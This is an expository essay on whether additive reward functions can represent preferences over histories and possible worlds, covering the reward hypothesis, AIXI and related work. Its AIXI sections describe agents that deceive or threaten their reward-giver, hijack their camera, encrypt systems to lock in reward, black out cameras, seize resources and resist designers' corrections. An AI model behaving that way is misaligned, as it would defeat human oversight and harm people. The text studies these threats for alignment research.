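# Can additive reward functions represent preferences over possible worlds?

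## Reward functions, utility functions and possible worlds

Reward functions and utility functions both describe mathematically what an agent is trying to achieve. A reward function gives a number at each time step, and the agent tries to make the total large. A utility function gives one number to a whole outcome, such as a complete course of events, and the agent tries to bring about outcomes with high numbers. Reward functions belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Utility functions come from decision theory, and much theoretical work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend) relies on them. Given a preference over whole courses of events, is there always a reward function whose totals reproduce it?

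The answer matters because researchers carry conclusions from one description to the other. Stuart Armstrong gave this reason for asking the question in his 2018 post *Utility versus Reward function*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and similar groups had built their background knowledge around utility functions, while reinforcement learning researchers worked with rewards. Both descriptions remain in use. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models an agent that maximises expected utility over the final outcomes of a decision tree, and describes this as the standard assumption about rational choice of means in the machine learning and AI safety literatures. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) attaches a reward to each state and ranks ways of behaving by their long-run average reward. A theorem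 about the first kind of agent need not hold for the second. If the proof covers every possible ranking of outcomes, some of those rankings may depend on how the agent reached its current state, and a reward attached to states may be unable to produce them. Similarly, a result about state-based rewards may fail for an agent whose utility depends on something it did the day before.

### Agents, environments and histories

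Sutton and Barto (2018), in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, call the learner and decision-maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. The environment includes anything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's own motors and sensors. At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation.

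A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, finite or infinite. A possible world is a complete way things could be, so it contains the agent's history and everything the agent never observes. Many worlds can therefore share the same history. Suppose a household robot posts a letter and never hears of it again. In one world the letter arrives and in another it slips behind a sorting machine, but the robot's history is identical in both. A utility function can be defined on histories or on worlds. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) begins with one on histories, with values between 0 and 1, whereas Armstrong defines utility on worlds and groups the worlds by the history they contain. The choice matters to anyone who cares whether the letter arrives, because a utility function on histories gives both worlds the same value. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal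 AI* (2009), which defines utility on sequences of perceptions, compares doing so to a person caring about the perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves.

A policy specifies which action an agent takes, or the probability of each action, after each history or in each state. Armstrong points out that even an agent with a utility function over worlds can act only through a policy, because it can base its actions only on its prior beliefs and its observations.

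A state is a description of the current situation. It has the Markov property when it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, treats this as a requirement on the description. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states with this property, a set of actions, and a function $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of moving to state $s'$ with reward $r$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In one of the chapter's examples, an office robot collects empty drink cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. The reward is 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot. Predicting the next charge level requires only the present level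 and the robot's action.

### From rewards to returns

The return is the sum of the rewards over a history, after any discounting. For a history that stops at step $T$ the simplest return is $R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_T$. If the interaction never stops, a reward of 1 at every step is enough to make this sum infinite, and the usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

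$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots$$

With a discount factor $\gamma$, a constant reward of 1 gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0$, the agent cares only about the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, it gives later rewards more weight. An exercise in the chapter uses the rewards −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 with $\gamma = 0.5$. They sum to 12, but their discounted return is $-1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2$.

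The factor need not be constant. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lets it depend on the transition just made, so the third reward is multiplied by the product of the first two factors. A factor of 0 on some transition multiplies every later reward by 0, which is how the formula handles tasks that break into separate episodes.

An additive reward objective values a history by the sum of its rewards, which may be discounted. Wherever this sum is finite, it defines a utility function over histories. AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent, was originally defined to maximise a sum of rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces that sum with a general utility function over finite and infinite histories, of which the discounted sum is a special case. It is harder to express an arbitrary utility function as a sum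 of rewards.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open

Utility functions owe much of their standing to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over gambles (decision theorists also call them lotteries), which lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. The theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles, even if only to be indifferent between them.
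- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with someone who prefers an apple to a banana. That person should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identical flip that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. A preference meets all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value ranks all gambles in the same order as the preference.

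The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* shows how to derive utilities from preferences, using a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1. If the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has utility 3/4. If we had instead assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have utility 4, and the utilities would represent the same preferences. Preferences therefore determine utilities only after we choose a zero and a unit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) applies the same idea to rewards. It treats rewards as a notation whose meaning is the preference they generate, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself.

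Whoever applies the theorem chooses what counts as an outcome. The encyclopedia's version allows any finite set of outcomes, such as holidays, final positions in chess, histories or possible worlds. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, first state the theorem for abstract outcomes and then apply it to whole trajectories, which are finite sequences of transitions from one state to the next. The four conditions don't tie the utility of one trajectory to the utility of another, even if the two differ only in their last step. An agent with such preferences may therefore have to consult its entire past to decide what to do next. Accepting all four conditions gives every trajectory a utility, but no reason yet to think that this utility can be divided into a part for each step.

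### The reward hypothesis

Work in reinforcement learning normally assumes that utility does split into a sum of rewards. Richard Sutton stated this assumption explicitly in 2004 as the reward hypothesis. According to the version in Sutton and Barto's chapter, any goal or purpose can be treated, without loss, as maximising the expected sum of "a received scalar signal", a single number that arrives at each step. The chapter supports the idea with cases where a suitable signal is easy to find. An agent learning to escape a maze gets −1 for every step it spends inside, and an agent learning chess gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate dispute the hypothesis outright in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a separate claim that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as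 serving the maximisation of reward.

Sutton's wording conflates three properties of a reward: being additive, being Markov, and being observed by the agent. The can-collecting robot's reward can have all three. The robot is judged by its total reward, each reward depends only on the latest transition, and the robot observes each reward when it arrives. Small changes to the task, invented here for illustration, make each property fail while the other two hold.

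Suppose the robot still gets a point for each can at pickup, but the office manager judges the day by the robot's single best hour. The manager's valuation is no longer additive, because it isn't the sum of the points. Now suppose the manager values the day by the sum again, but a can earns a point only if the robot has not already visited that room today. The reward is additive and the robot receives it, but it is not Markov, because it depends on which rooms the robot has visited and the state consists only of the battery level. Finally, suppose a clerk credits only cans of one alloy, which the robot's sensors cannot tell from the others, and records the credits in a ledger the robot never sees. The reward is additive and depends only on the can just collected, but the robot does not observe it.

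Papers differ on whether the agent observes its reward. Silver and colleagues treat reward as a special observation that the agent receives at every step. Bowling and colleagues distinguish two readings of "received". With subjective goals, the agent observes the reward or can compute it from its observations. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who may see more than the agent does and supplies the reward from outside. Armstrong notes that utility is different, because an agent can act to raise its expected utility without ever "receiving" any.

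The Markov property carries most of the weight in the dispute over the hypothesis, because additivity costs very little without it. Take any utility function $u$ on finite histories. Following Bowling and colleagues, let the reward for a transition $t$ after a history $h$ be the change in utility that the transition brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

Here $h \cdot t$ is the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. When we sum these rewards over a history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history minus the utility of the empty one. The second term is the same for every history, so the sums rank histories, and gambles over them, exactly as $u$ does. However, in general, computing the reward requires a record of everything that has happened.

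Two writers can therefore disagree about whether rewards suffice and both be right, if they mean different things by "reward function". Armstrong's reward function may depend on all previous actions and observations, while the textbook's depends only on the latest transition. A reward of the textbook kind, called a Markov reward, is much more restrictive and can represent a preference only if the preference meets a further condition.

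### A promise in two versions

In an invented example, an agent either promises to deliver a parcel (P) or stays silent (S) on day 1. On day 2 it either delivers the parcel (D) or does nothing (N). The state on day 2 is the same whether or not the agent promised, because it is in the same depot with the same parcel. The promise is still part of the history, which includes every action the agent has taken.

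In version A, the best history is a kept promise and the worst is a broken one. An unpromised delivery is mildly welcome.

| Version A | Delivers (D) | Does nothing (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises (P) | 3 | −4 |
| Stays silent (S) | 1 | 0 |

Version B differs in one entry. The recipient does not want a parcel that nobody promised, so silence followed by delivery now ranks below silence followed by no delivery.

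| Version B | Delivers (D) | Does nothing (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises (P) | 3 | −4 |
| Stays silent (S) | −1 | 0 |

These are utilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, so their sizes matter as well as their order. If the agent will keep a promise with probability $q$, making one has an expected utility of $3q - 4(1-q) = 7q - 4$. In both versions, promising is better than staying silent and doing nothing only when $q$ is above 4/7. Both tables assign each utility to a whole two-day history, without dividing it between day 1 and day 2.

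## Choosing what the preferences rank

The two promise tables rank two-day histories, so they leave out whatever happens to the parcel afterwards. A preference cannot depend on differences that are left out of its domain, the set of things it ranks. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that every systematic model of expected utility should include a rule for when two outcomes count as the same.

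The table below compares five domains. The pairs of worlds are invented, and in each an agent has a parcel to deliver.

| What the preference ranks | What it can distinguish | Two worlds it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | The numbers that arrive as reward | The manager presses the reward button because the parcel arrived, or because the agent lied about it |
| Observation histories | Everything the agent's sensors report | The camera films a real delivery, or the agent feeds it a recording that looks exactly the same |
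| Action-observation histories | The sensor reports and the agent's own actions | The agent leaves the parcel in a locker and hears nothing more. The recipient collects it, or a thief does |
| Final world states | Everything true at the end, seen or unseen | The delivery kept a promise, or nobody had promised it, and no memory or record of a promise survives |
| Whole worlds | Everything that ever happens, seen or unseen | Two agents in one universe have identical memories, and only one agent's parcel arrives. "I" am the lucky one, or the other |

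A domain lower down is not always finer than the one above it. An agent with preferences over final states can object to the thief but not to the broken promise, while one with preferences over action-observation histories can object to the broken promise but not to the thief. Even a complete description of the universe does not specify which inhabitant is doing the ranking.

### AIXI and its reward channel

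Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, ranks reward signals. In each cycle it outputs an action $y$ and receives a perception $x$, and part of every perception is a reward $r(x)$. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every computer program $q$ that could be turning its actions into its perceptions. A program that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight, and programs that contradict past perceptions drop out. For an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, the choice at step $k$ is

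$$\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\big(r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The alternating maxima and sums describe planning: at each step the agent takes the best action and then averages over the perceptions that might follow. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that turn the actions $y_{1:m}$ into the perceptions $x_{1:m}$. (Hutter also divides by a constant to turn weights into probabilities, which never changes the best action.)

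AIXI values only the rewards in its perceptions. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Anja Heinisch imagines that AIXI gets its reward whenever a human called Bob pushes a button. A clever enough AIXI will work out that it can get the reward without furthering Bob's goals, by threatening him, deceiving him, or getting someone else to take his place. If a box computes the reward and shows it on a screen, the agent may find a way to reprogram the box.

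Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed this worry into a general argument in a 2022 paper, which Cohen and Hutter summarise in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that truly reports how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which acts to make it as high as possible. The agent's past rewards fit two hypotheses equally well: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera sees. A rational agent will test them if doing so gives up little reward, for instance by putting a paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward it then remembers matches the paper, which rules out the box hypothesis, so the agent tries to maximise what the camera sees from then on.

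Such an agent is dangerous because it can always spend more energy to make it likelier that the camera sees a 1 forever, by guarding the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays and interfering humans. It therefore competes with people for all usable energy. For this last step, Cohen and Hutter assume that an agent can gain that much power and that advanced agents can beat humans in a direct contest. The earlier step requires an agent with no strong innate convictions about where its reward comes from.

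The paper test could have had only one result, because the reward reaches the agent through the camera. Whenever the box and the camera disagree, the reward the agent receives matches the camera, so more experience will never confirm the hypothesis the designers had in mind. The argument is persuasive for AIXI, whose objective is by definition the received number.

It is weaker against agents that treat reward differently. De Font Reaulx, in slides from 2026, treats a reward signal as evidence about what is valuable, just as a signal on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. On this view, manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, which an agent can discount once it knows the source. Such an agent would learn from the paper test how its reward channel works, but not what to want. Its designers would still need a way to give it a goal other than "whatever the number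 tracks".

### Moving the reward inside the program

Heinisch proposed taking the reward channel out of the objective. She replaced the sum $r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)$ with a single utility $U(y_{1:m}x_{1:m})$ for the whole sequence of actions and perceptions. She called the new problem both strictly harder and strictly safer, because somebody must know the utility function ahead of time instead of handing out rewards along the way. She thought the really hard part was recognising and describing the patterns in the universe that people value.

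Alex Mennen replied in December 2012 with *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, objecting that a utility over histories still depends only on what the agent sees and does. Such a utility could assign low utility to actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the prohibition. Mennen therefore wanted utility to depend on what actually happens. In AIXI's model, the program $q$ and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, so the domain of $U$ should be pairs of a program and an action sequence.

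The formula above has no room for such a $U$. The rewards stand to the left of the sum over programs, where $q$ does not yet refer to anything. But the total reward depends only on the perceptions, so it is the same for every program in the sum, and Mennen could move it inside:

$$\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}\big(r(x_k)+\cdots+r(x_m)\big)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

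This is the same agent, making the same choices. The rewards now stand where $q$ is available, and Mennen replaced them:

$$\arg\max_{y_k}\sum_{x_k}\cdots\max_{y_m}\sum_{x_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,q(y_{1:m})=x_{1:m}}U(q,y_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Take the parcel in the locker, and suppose only two programs fit the agent's history. In a 100-bit program the recipient collects the parcel, which has utility 1. In a 101-bit program a thief takes it, which has utility 0. The shorter program has twice the weight, so the expected utility of this history is 2/3. A utility function over histories could have given it the value 2/3 directly. Heinisch made the general point in the comments on Mennen's post, and with Mennen's correction to her formula it reads

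$$U'(y_{1:m}x_{1:m})=\frac{\sum_q U(q,y_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

where both sums run over the programs that fit the history. An agent with utility $U'$ over histories acts exactly like Mennen's. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, use the same kind of conversion, which they call a "type cast", to compare a human's utility over the states of the world with an agent's utility over what it observes. Once beliefs are fixed, then, a utility over worlds always yields one over histories, and from there one can go on to build a reward. The choice of domain changes what a designer has to write down, and it decides whether the agent's beliefs stay separate from its values or disappear into $U'$.

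### Does this remove the incentive to tamper?

Mennen claimed that with the new formula "there is no danger of the agent wireheading". An agent wireheads when it seizes control of its own reward or input.

The claim has considerable merit. Suppose the agent can play a recording of a successful parcel delivery into its own camera. AIXI values this as much as delivering the parcel if the reward is the same. Mennen's agent works out what playing the recording would bring about in each program, and in any ordinary program the parcel stays in the depot. A correct $U$ gives that outcome a low value, whatever the camera shows. Playing the recording would also deprive the agent of information it could have used later.

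Everitt and Hutter describe an imaginary automated system administrator that notices an almost perfect correlation between a variable in memory and its own reward. It raises the variable far beyond the normal range, then encrypts the whole computer so that nobody can lower it again. One remedy is to have the agent score imagined futures with its present reward function instead of predicting which rewards it will receive. It then gains nothing by changing the variable or replacing the reward function. But the reward function still takes observations as its input, so a surveillance agent rewarded for low crime figures could black out its cameras. A $U$ that reads the program directly also prevents this, provided that somebody can write such a $U$.

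Most of the difficulty is now in writing $U$, which has to compute everything that happens in a program and rate how desirable it is. A program is a string of bits without labels. One program might simulate particles, another might track streets and vans, and a third might store only a long list of camera images, yet all three could produce the same perceptions. To value delivered parcels, $U$ must identify the parcel in each program or determine that there isn't one.

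Heinisch made this objection in the comments. She wrote that Mennen's formula solves the problem only if we can specify which environments contain things like delusion boxes, devices that alter the agent's perceptions before they reach it. Mennen answered that AIXI already considers programs that imitate ordinary ones while doing something else in the background. This addresses the agent's uncertainty about which program is running, but somebody must still write a $U$ that gives deceptive programs a low value. Suppose $U$ identifies parcels by a pattern in the program's memory, and a computer game running inside the world would produce the same pattern. The agent then does best by running the game, even though the recipient gets no parcel. This exploits a mistake in $U$ without altering the agent's inputs.

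Mennen's formula also inherits AIXI's assumption that the agent exists outside its environment and interacts with it only through set channels. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic". $U$ is outside every program $q$, so nothing that happens in the world can alter it. On a real computer, the utility function would be stored in memory that the agent's actions might affect. Heinisch noted that accidents, programmers correcting a mistake, or the agent itself could rewrite it. According to Everitt and Hutter, an agent that foresees how such a change would affect its later actions has a reason to protect its utility function, including from its designers' corrections. An agent that ignores the possibility of such changes has no reason to resist correction or guard against hackers.

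Mennen also assumed that $U$ is bounded, since otherwise the sum over programs might not converge. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* had proved in 2009 that, under certain assumptions about the agent's hypotheses, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. Endless lifetimes require a further condition on $U$.

Later work in this line has returned to histories. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* cites Mennen's post among its predecessors, but its general utility function assigns utilities to histories rather than programs. Whoever chooses that function still has to work out which histories are evidence that a parcel was delivered.

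### Rewards that the agent never sees

AIXI receives its rewards through an input channel, but a reward doesn't have to be observed. For example, the reward at each moment could be the net happiness in the world at that moment, whether or not the agent can measure it. An agent that maximises the expected sum of these rewards cares about the world as a utilitarian does. It gains nothing by covering a camera, because its rewards don't depend on what the camera records. Much of the case against rewards is therefore a case against *received* rewards, and it applies equally to a utility function that takes only observations as input.

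The reply has limits, since it works for happiness because a utilitarian already thinks of value as a total. Even for happiness, adding up the world's total moment by moment requires a single clock for the universe, and under relativity there is no such clock. One could add up happiness person by person instead, but then the terms of the sum would not be rewards at time steps.

Rewards the agent can't see also make learning harder. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* starts with the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she may never see the result. An obvious way to handle this is to replace the true reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen. This leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged, so it makes no difference to an agent that only wants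 to choose well as judged by its own beliefs.

The replacement does change how we judge learning. The standard measure, Bayesian regret, is the average gap between what the agent achieves and what it would have achieved if it had known the true environment from the start. In a simple version of Kosoy's example, an agent has two buttons and sees the same blank screen whichever it presses. Either the left button always earns 1 and the right one 0, or the reverse, with equal odds. Every policy earns 1/2 per step on average, whereas an agent that knew the truth would earn 1, so the regret is 1/2 at every step. After the replacement, both buttons have an expected reward of 1/2, so the regret is zero even though the agent has learned nothing.

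According to Kosoy, the problem is that this reward depends on a label in the model that makes no observable difference, as if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence changes nothing else in the world. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to "instrumental states". An instrumental state specifies how likely each observation is under every course of action the agent might take from now on, so two situations that no experiment could tell apart count as a single state. The reward must vary continuously with the state, and the reward of a probabilistic mixture of states must be the weighted average of their rewards, as with gambles in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Kosoy proves that for every such reward function, the agent can run an experiment that is certain to end and whose result is an unbiased estimate of the reward in the starting state.

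Experiments can destroy what an agent values. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants there to be paperclips inside a closed box. It shapes scrap metal in the box by pulling levers on the outside, and the sounds give it a rough idea of what is happening inside. Opening a shutter lets it see the metal, but also makes the machinery move chaotically and ruin whatever is there. The agent should open the shutter now and then to learn what the levers do, but spend most of its life with the shutter closed, producing paperclips it cannot see.

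Kosoy's domain makes fewer distinctions than Mennen's so that the agent can learn. Mennen's $U$ may give different values to two programs that would respond identically to everything the agent could ever do. Kosoy's instrumental states treat such programs as the same, which seems harmless for the Flying Spaghetti Monster but much less so for the agent's own death. Kosoy considers a bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stepping in front of the bullets. If the destroyed robot's observations are the same whatever happens next, all the worlds after its destruction form one instrumental state and have one reward, so the robot cannot prefer dying and saving the person to dying for nothing. Kosoy discusses several repairs. One is to allow arbitrary rewards after death, but this removes the guarantee that the agent can learn. Another is to let the agent consult an adviser who knows which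 situations are dangerous.

### Valuing events instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) argues against starting from whole worlds, even though they look like the safest domain for preferences because they leave out the least. Demski criticizes "reductive utility", the view that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, preferences are a function from worlds to numbers, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy.

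Demski's first complaint also came up with Mennen's formula. If a world is an arrangement of quarks and someone values beauty, the utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. The second complaint is that even a simple preference can have no computable utility function over worlds. Suppose you get 10 for pressing a button on any day you like, and −10 if you never press it. A world can be written as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on every other day. A program can search for the 1, but if the string is all zeros the search never ends, because no finite stretch of zeros rules out a later press.

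The alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. Their framework starts from events, such as "the recipient collects the parcel", which one can combine with "and", "or" and "not". A world would be an event so specific that it settles everything, and the axioms assume that there are none: any event, however detailed, divides into more specific ones. Each event $A$ has a probability $P(A)$ and a value $V(A)$, and the two must fit together. If $A$ and $B$ cannot both happen,

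$$V(A\text{ or }B)=\frac{P(A)\,V(A)+P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}$$

Leaving the parcel in the locker has value 2/3, because there is a 2/3 chance that the recipient collects it (value 1) and a 1/3 chance that a thief does (value 0). Mennen's formula gave the same value, but this calculation doesn't require describing a complete world or looking for a parcel inside a program.

The button causes no trouble in this simple case, where pressing it is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/4 to pressing on day 1, 1/8 to day 2 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. Its expected value is $10 \times 1/2 - 10 \times 1/2 = 0$. After a day without a press, the probability of never pressing rises to 2/3 and the expected value falls to about −3.3. After a second day it is −6. These values are easy to calculate, and since pressing is worth 10, the agent presses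 at once. Demski does not offer this as a full solution. In harder cases, where waiting brings some real benefit, an agent could keep believing that it will eventually press the button and never do so.

Kosoy later reviewed the post and agreed that describing values in terms of fundamental physics is a real problem, but thought the Jeffrey-Bolker framework provides at most a hint of a solution. In Kosoy's view, a complete solution would need to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their values, and include a proof of something useful about the result. Kosoy also argues that progress doesn't require giving up utility functions, pointing to infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary expected values with a version for imprecise beliefs. Kosoy concedes that this theory has a drawback, a restriction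 on preferences called the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy doubts that we need preferences like the one about the button, and doubts that the framework makes them as manageable as Demski suggests. The calculation above was easy because the probabilities were convenient. In Kosoy's counterexample, a computer program is picked at random, and the button is pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. We can compute the chance of a press on any given day by running the possible programs for that many steps. But the chance that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. An agent that values events directly would face this problem just as much as one that values worlds.

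## Testing whether the preferences add up over time

Suppose the preferences rank histories and satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so every history has a utility. Further conditions determine whether that utility splits into contributions from single steps. The table lists these conditions from weakest to strongest. Here $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with the transition $t$ and continues with $h$, and the empty history has utility 0.

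| Condition | Utility it yields |
|---|---|
| The four axioms alone | Any number $u(h)$ for each history |
| Memorylessness | $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)$, with $m(t) > 0$ |
| Temporal indifference | $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$, with $0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1$ |
| Additivity | $u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + u(h)$ |
| Path-obliviousness | $u(h) = \phi(\text{last state}) - \phi(\text{first state})$ |

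Each condition is added to the four axioms, and preferences that satisfy the axioms meet it exactly when a utility function of the form beside it represents them. Stronger conditions leave fewer numbers to specify. For example, if there are ten possible transitions and any can follow any other, there are a million six-step histories. Under the axioms alone, each history can have an unrelated utility, so specifying the function takes a million numbers. Memorylessness reduces this to twenty, and additivity to ten.

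### Memorylessness

In a world whose states have the Markov property, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think it reasonable that the present state should be enough for comparing possible futures, as well as for predicting them. Let $\tau$ be any trajectory, and let $L$ and $M$ be gambles over what happens after it. Their memorylessness axiom is

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M$$

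where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". Whatever the agent has done so far, it ranks $L$ and $M$ as it would if it were starting afresh in its current state.

The formula in the table follows from the uniqueness of utilities. Take a single transition $t$. By memorylessness, the agent ranks gambles that begin with $t$ in the same order as it ranks what comes after $t$. So $u(t \cdot L)$ and $u(L)$ are two expected-utility functions for one ranking, and two such functions can differ only in their zero and their unit. Moving the zero adds a constant, $r(t)$. Changing the unit multiplies by a positive number, $m(t)$. A history of three transitions then has the utility

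$$r(t_1) + m(t_1)\,r(t_2) + m(t_1)\,m(t_2)\,r(t_3)$$

The multiplier works like a discount factor that depends on the transition, except that it may be greater than 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a decision process with these two numbers per transition an Affine-Reward MDP.

If an agent's preferences are memoryless, its past adds a constant to its total utility and multiplies the utility of what follows by a positive number. Neither changes which continuation is best, so as long as the utilities of infinite histories converge, some optimal policy depends only on the current state.

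Even when preferences are memoryless, combining the better parts can produce a worse whole. For example, a customer might get either a warm welcome ($r = 1$, $m = 2$) or a cold one ($r = 0$, $m = 1/2$), and then either a short delay, worth −2, or a long delay, worth −4. The warm welcome and the short delay are each better on their own. But the warm welcome doubles the disutility of the delay and the cold welcome halves it, so the warm welcome followed by the short delay has utility $1 + 2(-2) = -3$, while the cold welcome followed by the long delay has utility $0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-4) = -2$.

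### Additivity and path-obliviousness

The additivity axiom excludes such interactions. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be two trajectories that end in the same state, $L$ and $M$ gambles over what follows, and $N$ and $K$ any gambles at all. For every probability $q$,

$$(1-q)\,N + q\,(\tau_1 \cdot L) \;\succsim\; (1-q)\,K + q\,(\tau_1 \cdot M)$$

holds if and only if it still holds with $\tau_2$ in place of $\tau_1$. Memorylessness covers only the case where $N$ and $K$ are the same, so only the order of $L$ and $M$ matters. When $N$ and $K$ differ, the agent has to weigh the advantage of $L$ over $M$ against the advantage of $K$ over $N$. Additivity therefore requires the past to leave the *size* of the first advantage unchanged, as well as its direction.

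To see why the multiplier must be 1, toss a fair coin between a history $h$ and the empty history. Swapping heads and tails makes no difference to the agent. Now put $t$ in front of whatever happens on heads. By additivity, the agent must still be indifferent between the two versions: $t \cdot h$ on heads and nothing on tails, or $t$ alone on heads and $h$ on tails. Their expected utilities are therefore equal:

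$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(t) + m(t)\,u(h)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,r(t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u(h)$$

Unless $u(h)$ is zero, this gives $m(t) = 1$.

Ordinary discounting fails this test because its multiplier is $\gamma$ at every step. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recover discounting by changing the environment instead of the utility. If the interaction has a 10% chance of ending after each step, an undiscounted sum of rewards has the same expected value as a sum discounted by 0.9 per step.

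Path-obliviousness is stricter still, and suits goals for which only the result counts. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the examples of chess, tennis and freestyle swimming, in contrast to gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where judges score the whole performance. The axiom has the same form as additivity, but it lets us replace entire trajectories, including their starting states, as long as the probabilities of the final states stay the same. All routes between the same two states are then equally good, and any round trip has utility 0. If the agent can reach every state from some initial state, there is a function $\phi$ on states, called a potential, such that the utility of each trajectory is $\phi$ at its final state minus $\phi$ at its starting state.

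### Temporal indifference

Bowling and colleagues reach the discounted sum by another route. A bare preference doesn't come with numbers, but one can still express in it that one improvement is $\alpha$ times as large as another. Suppose that the improvement from $B'$ to $A'$ is $\alpha$ times the improvement from $B$ to $A$:

$$u(A') - u(B') = \alpha\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big)$$

Moving the negative terms across gives $u(A') + \alpha u(B) = u(B') + \alpha u(A)$. After division by $1 + \alpha$, the weights on each side add up to 1, so each side is the expected utility of a gamble. The equation therefore describes an indifference between two gambles:

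$$\tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}A' + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\alpha}B' + \tfrac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}A$$

For temporal indifference, let $A'$ and $B'$ be $A$ and $B$ with the transition $t$ in front, and write $\gamma(t)$ for $\alpha$:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

The condition is that every transition $t$ has a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 for which this indifference holds for all $A$ and $B$. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, this means that if a fair coin decides between two histories, the agent doesn't care which one has $t$ added at the start, even if it much prefers one history to the other.

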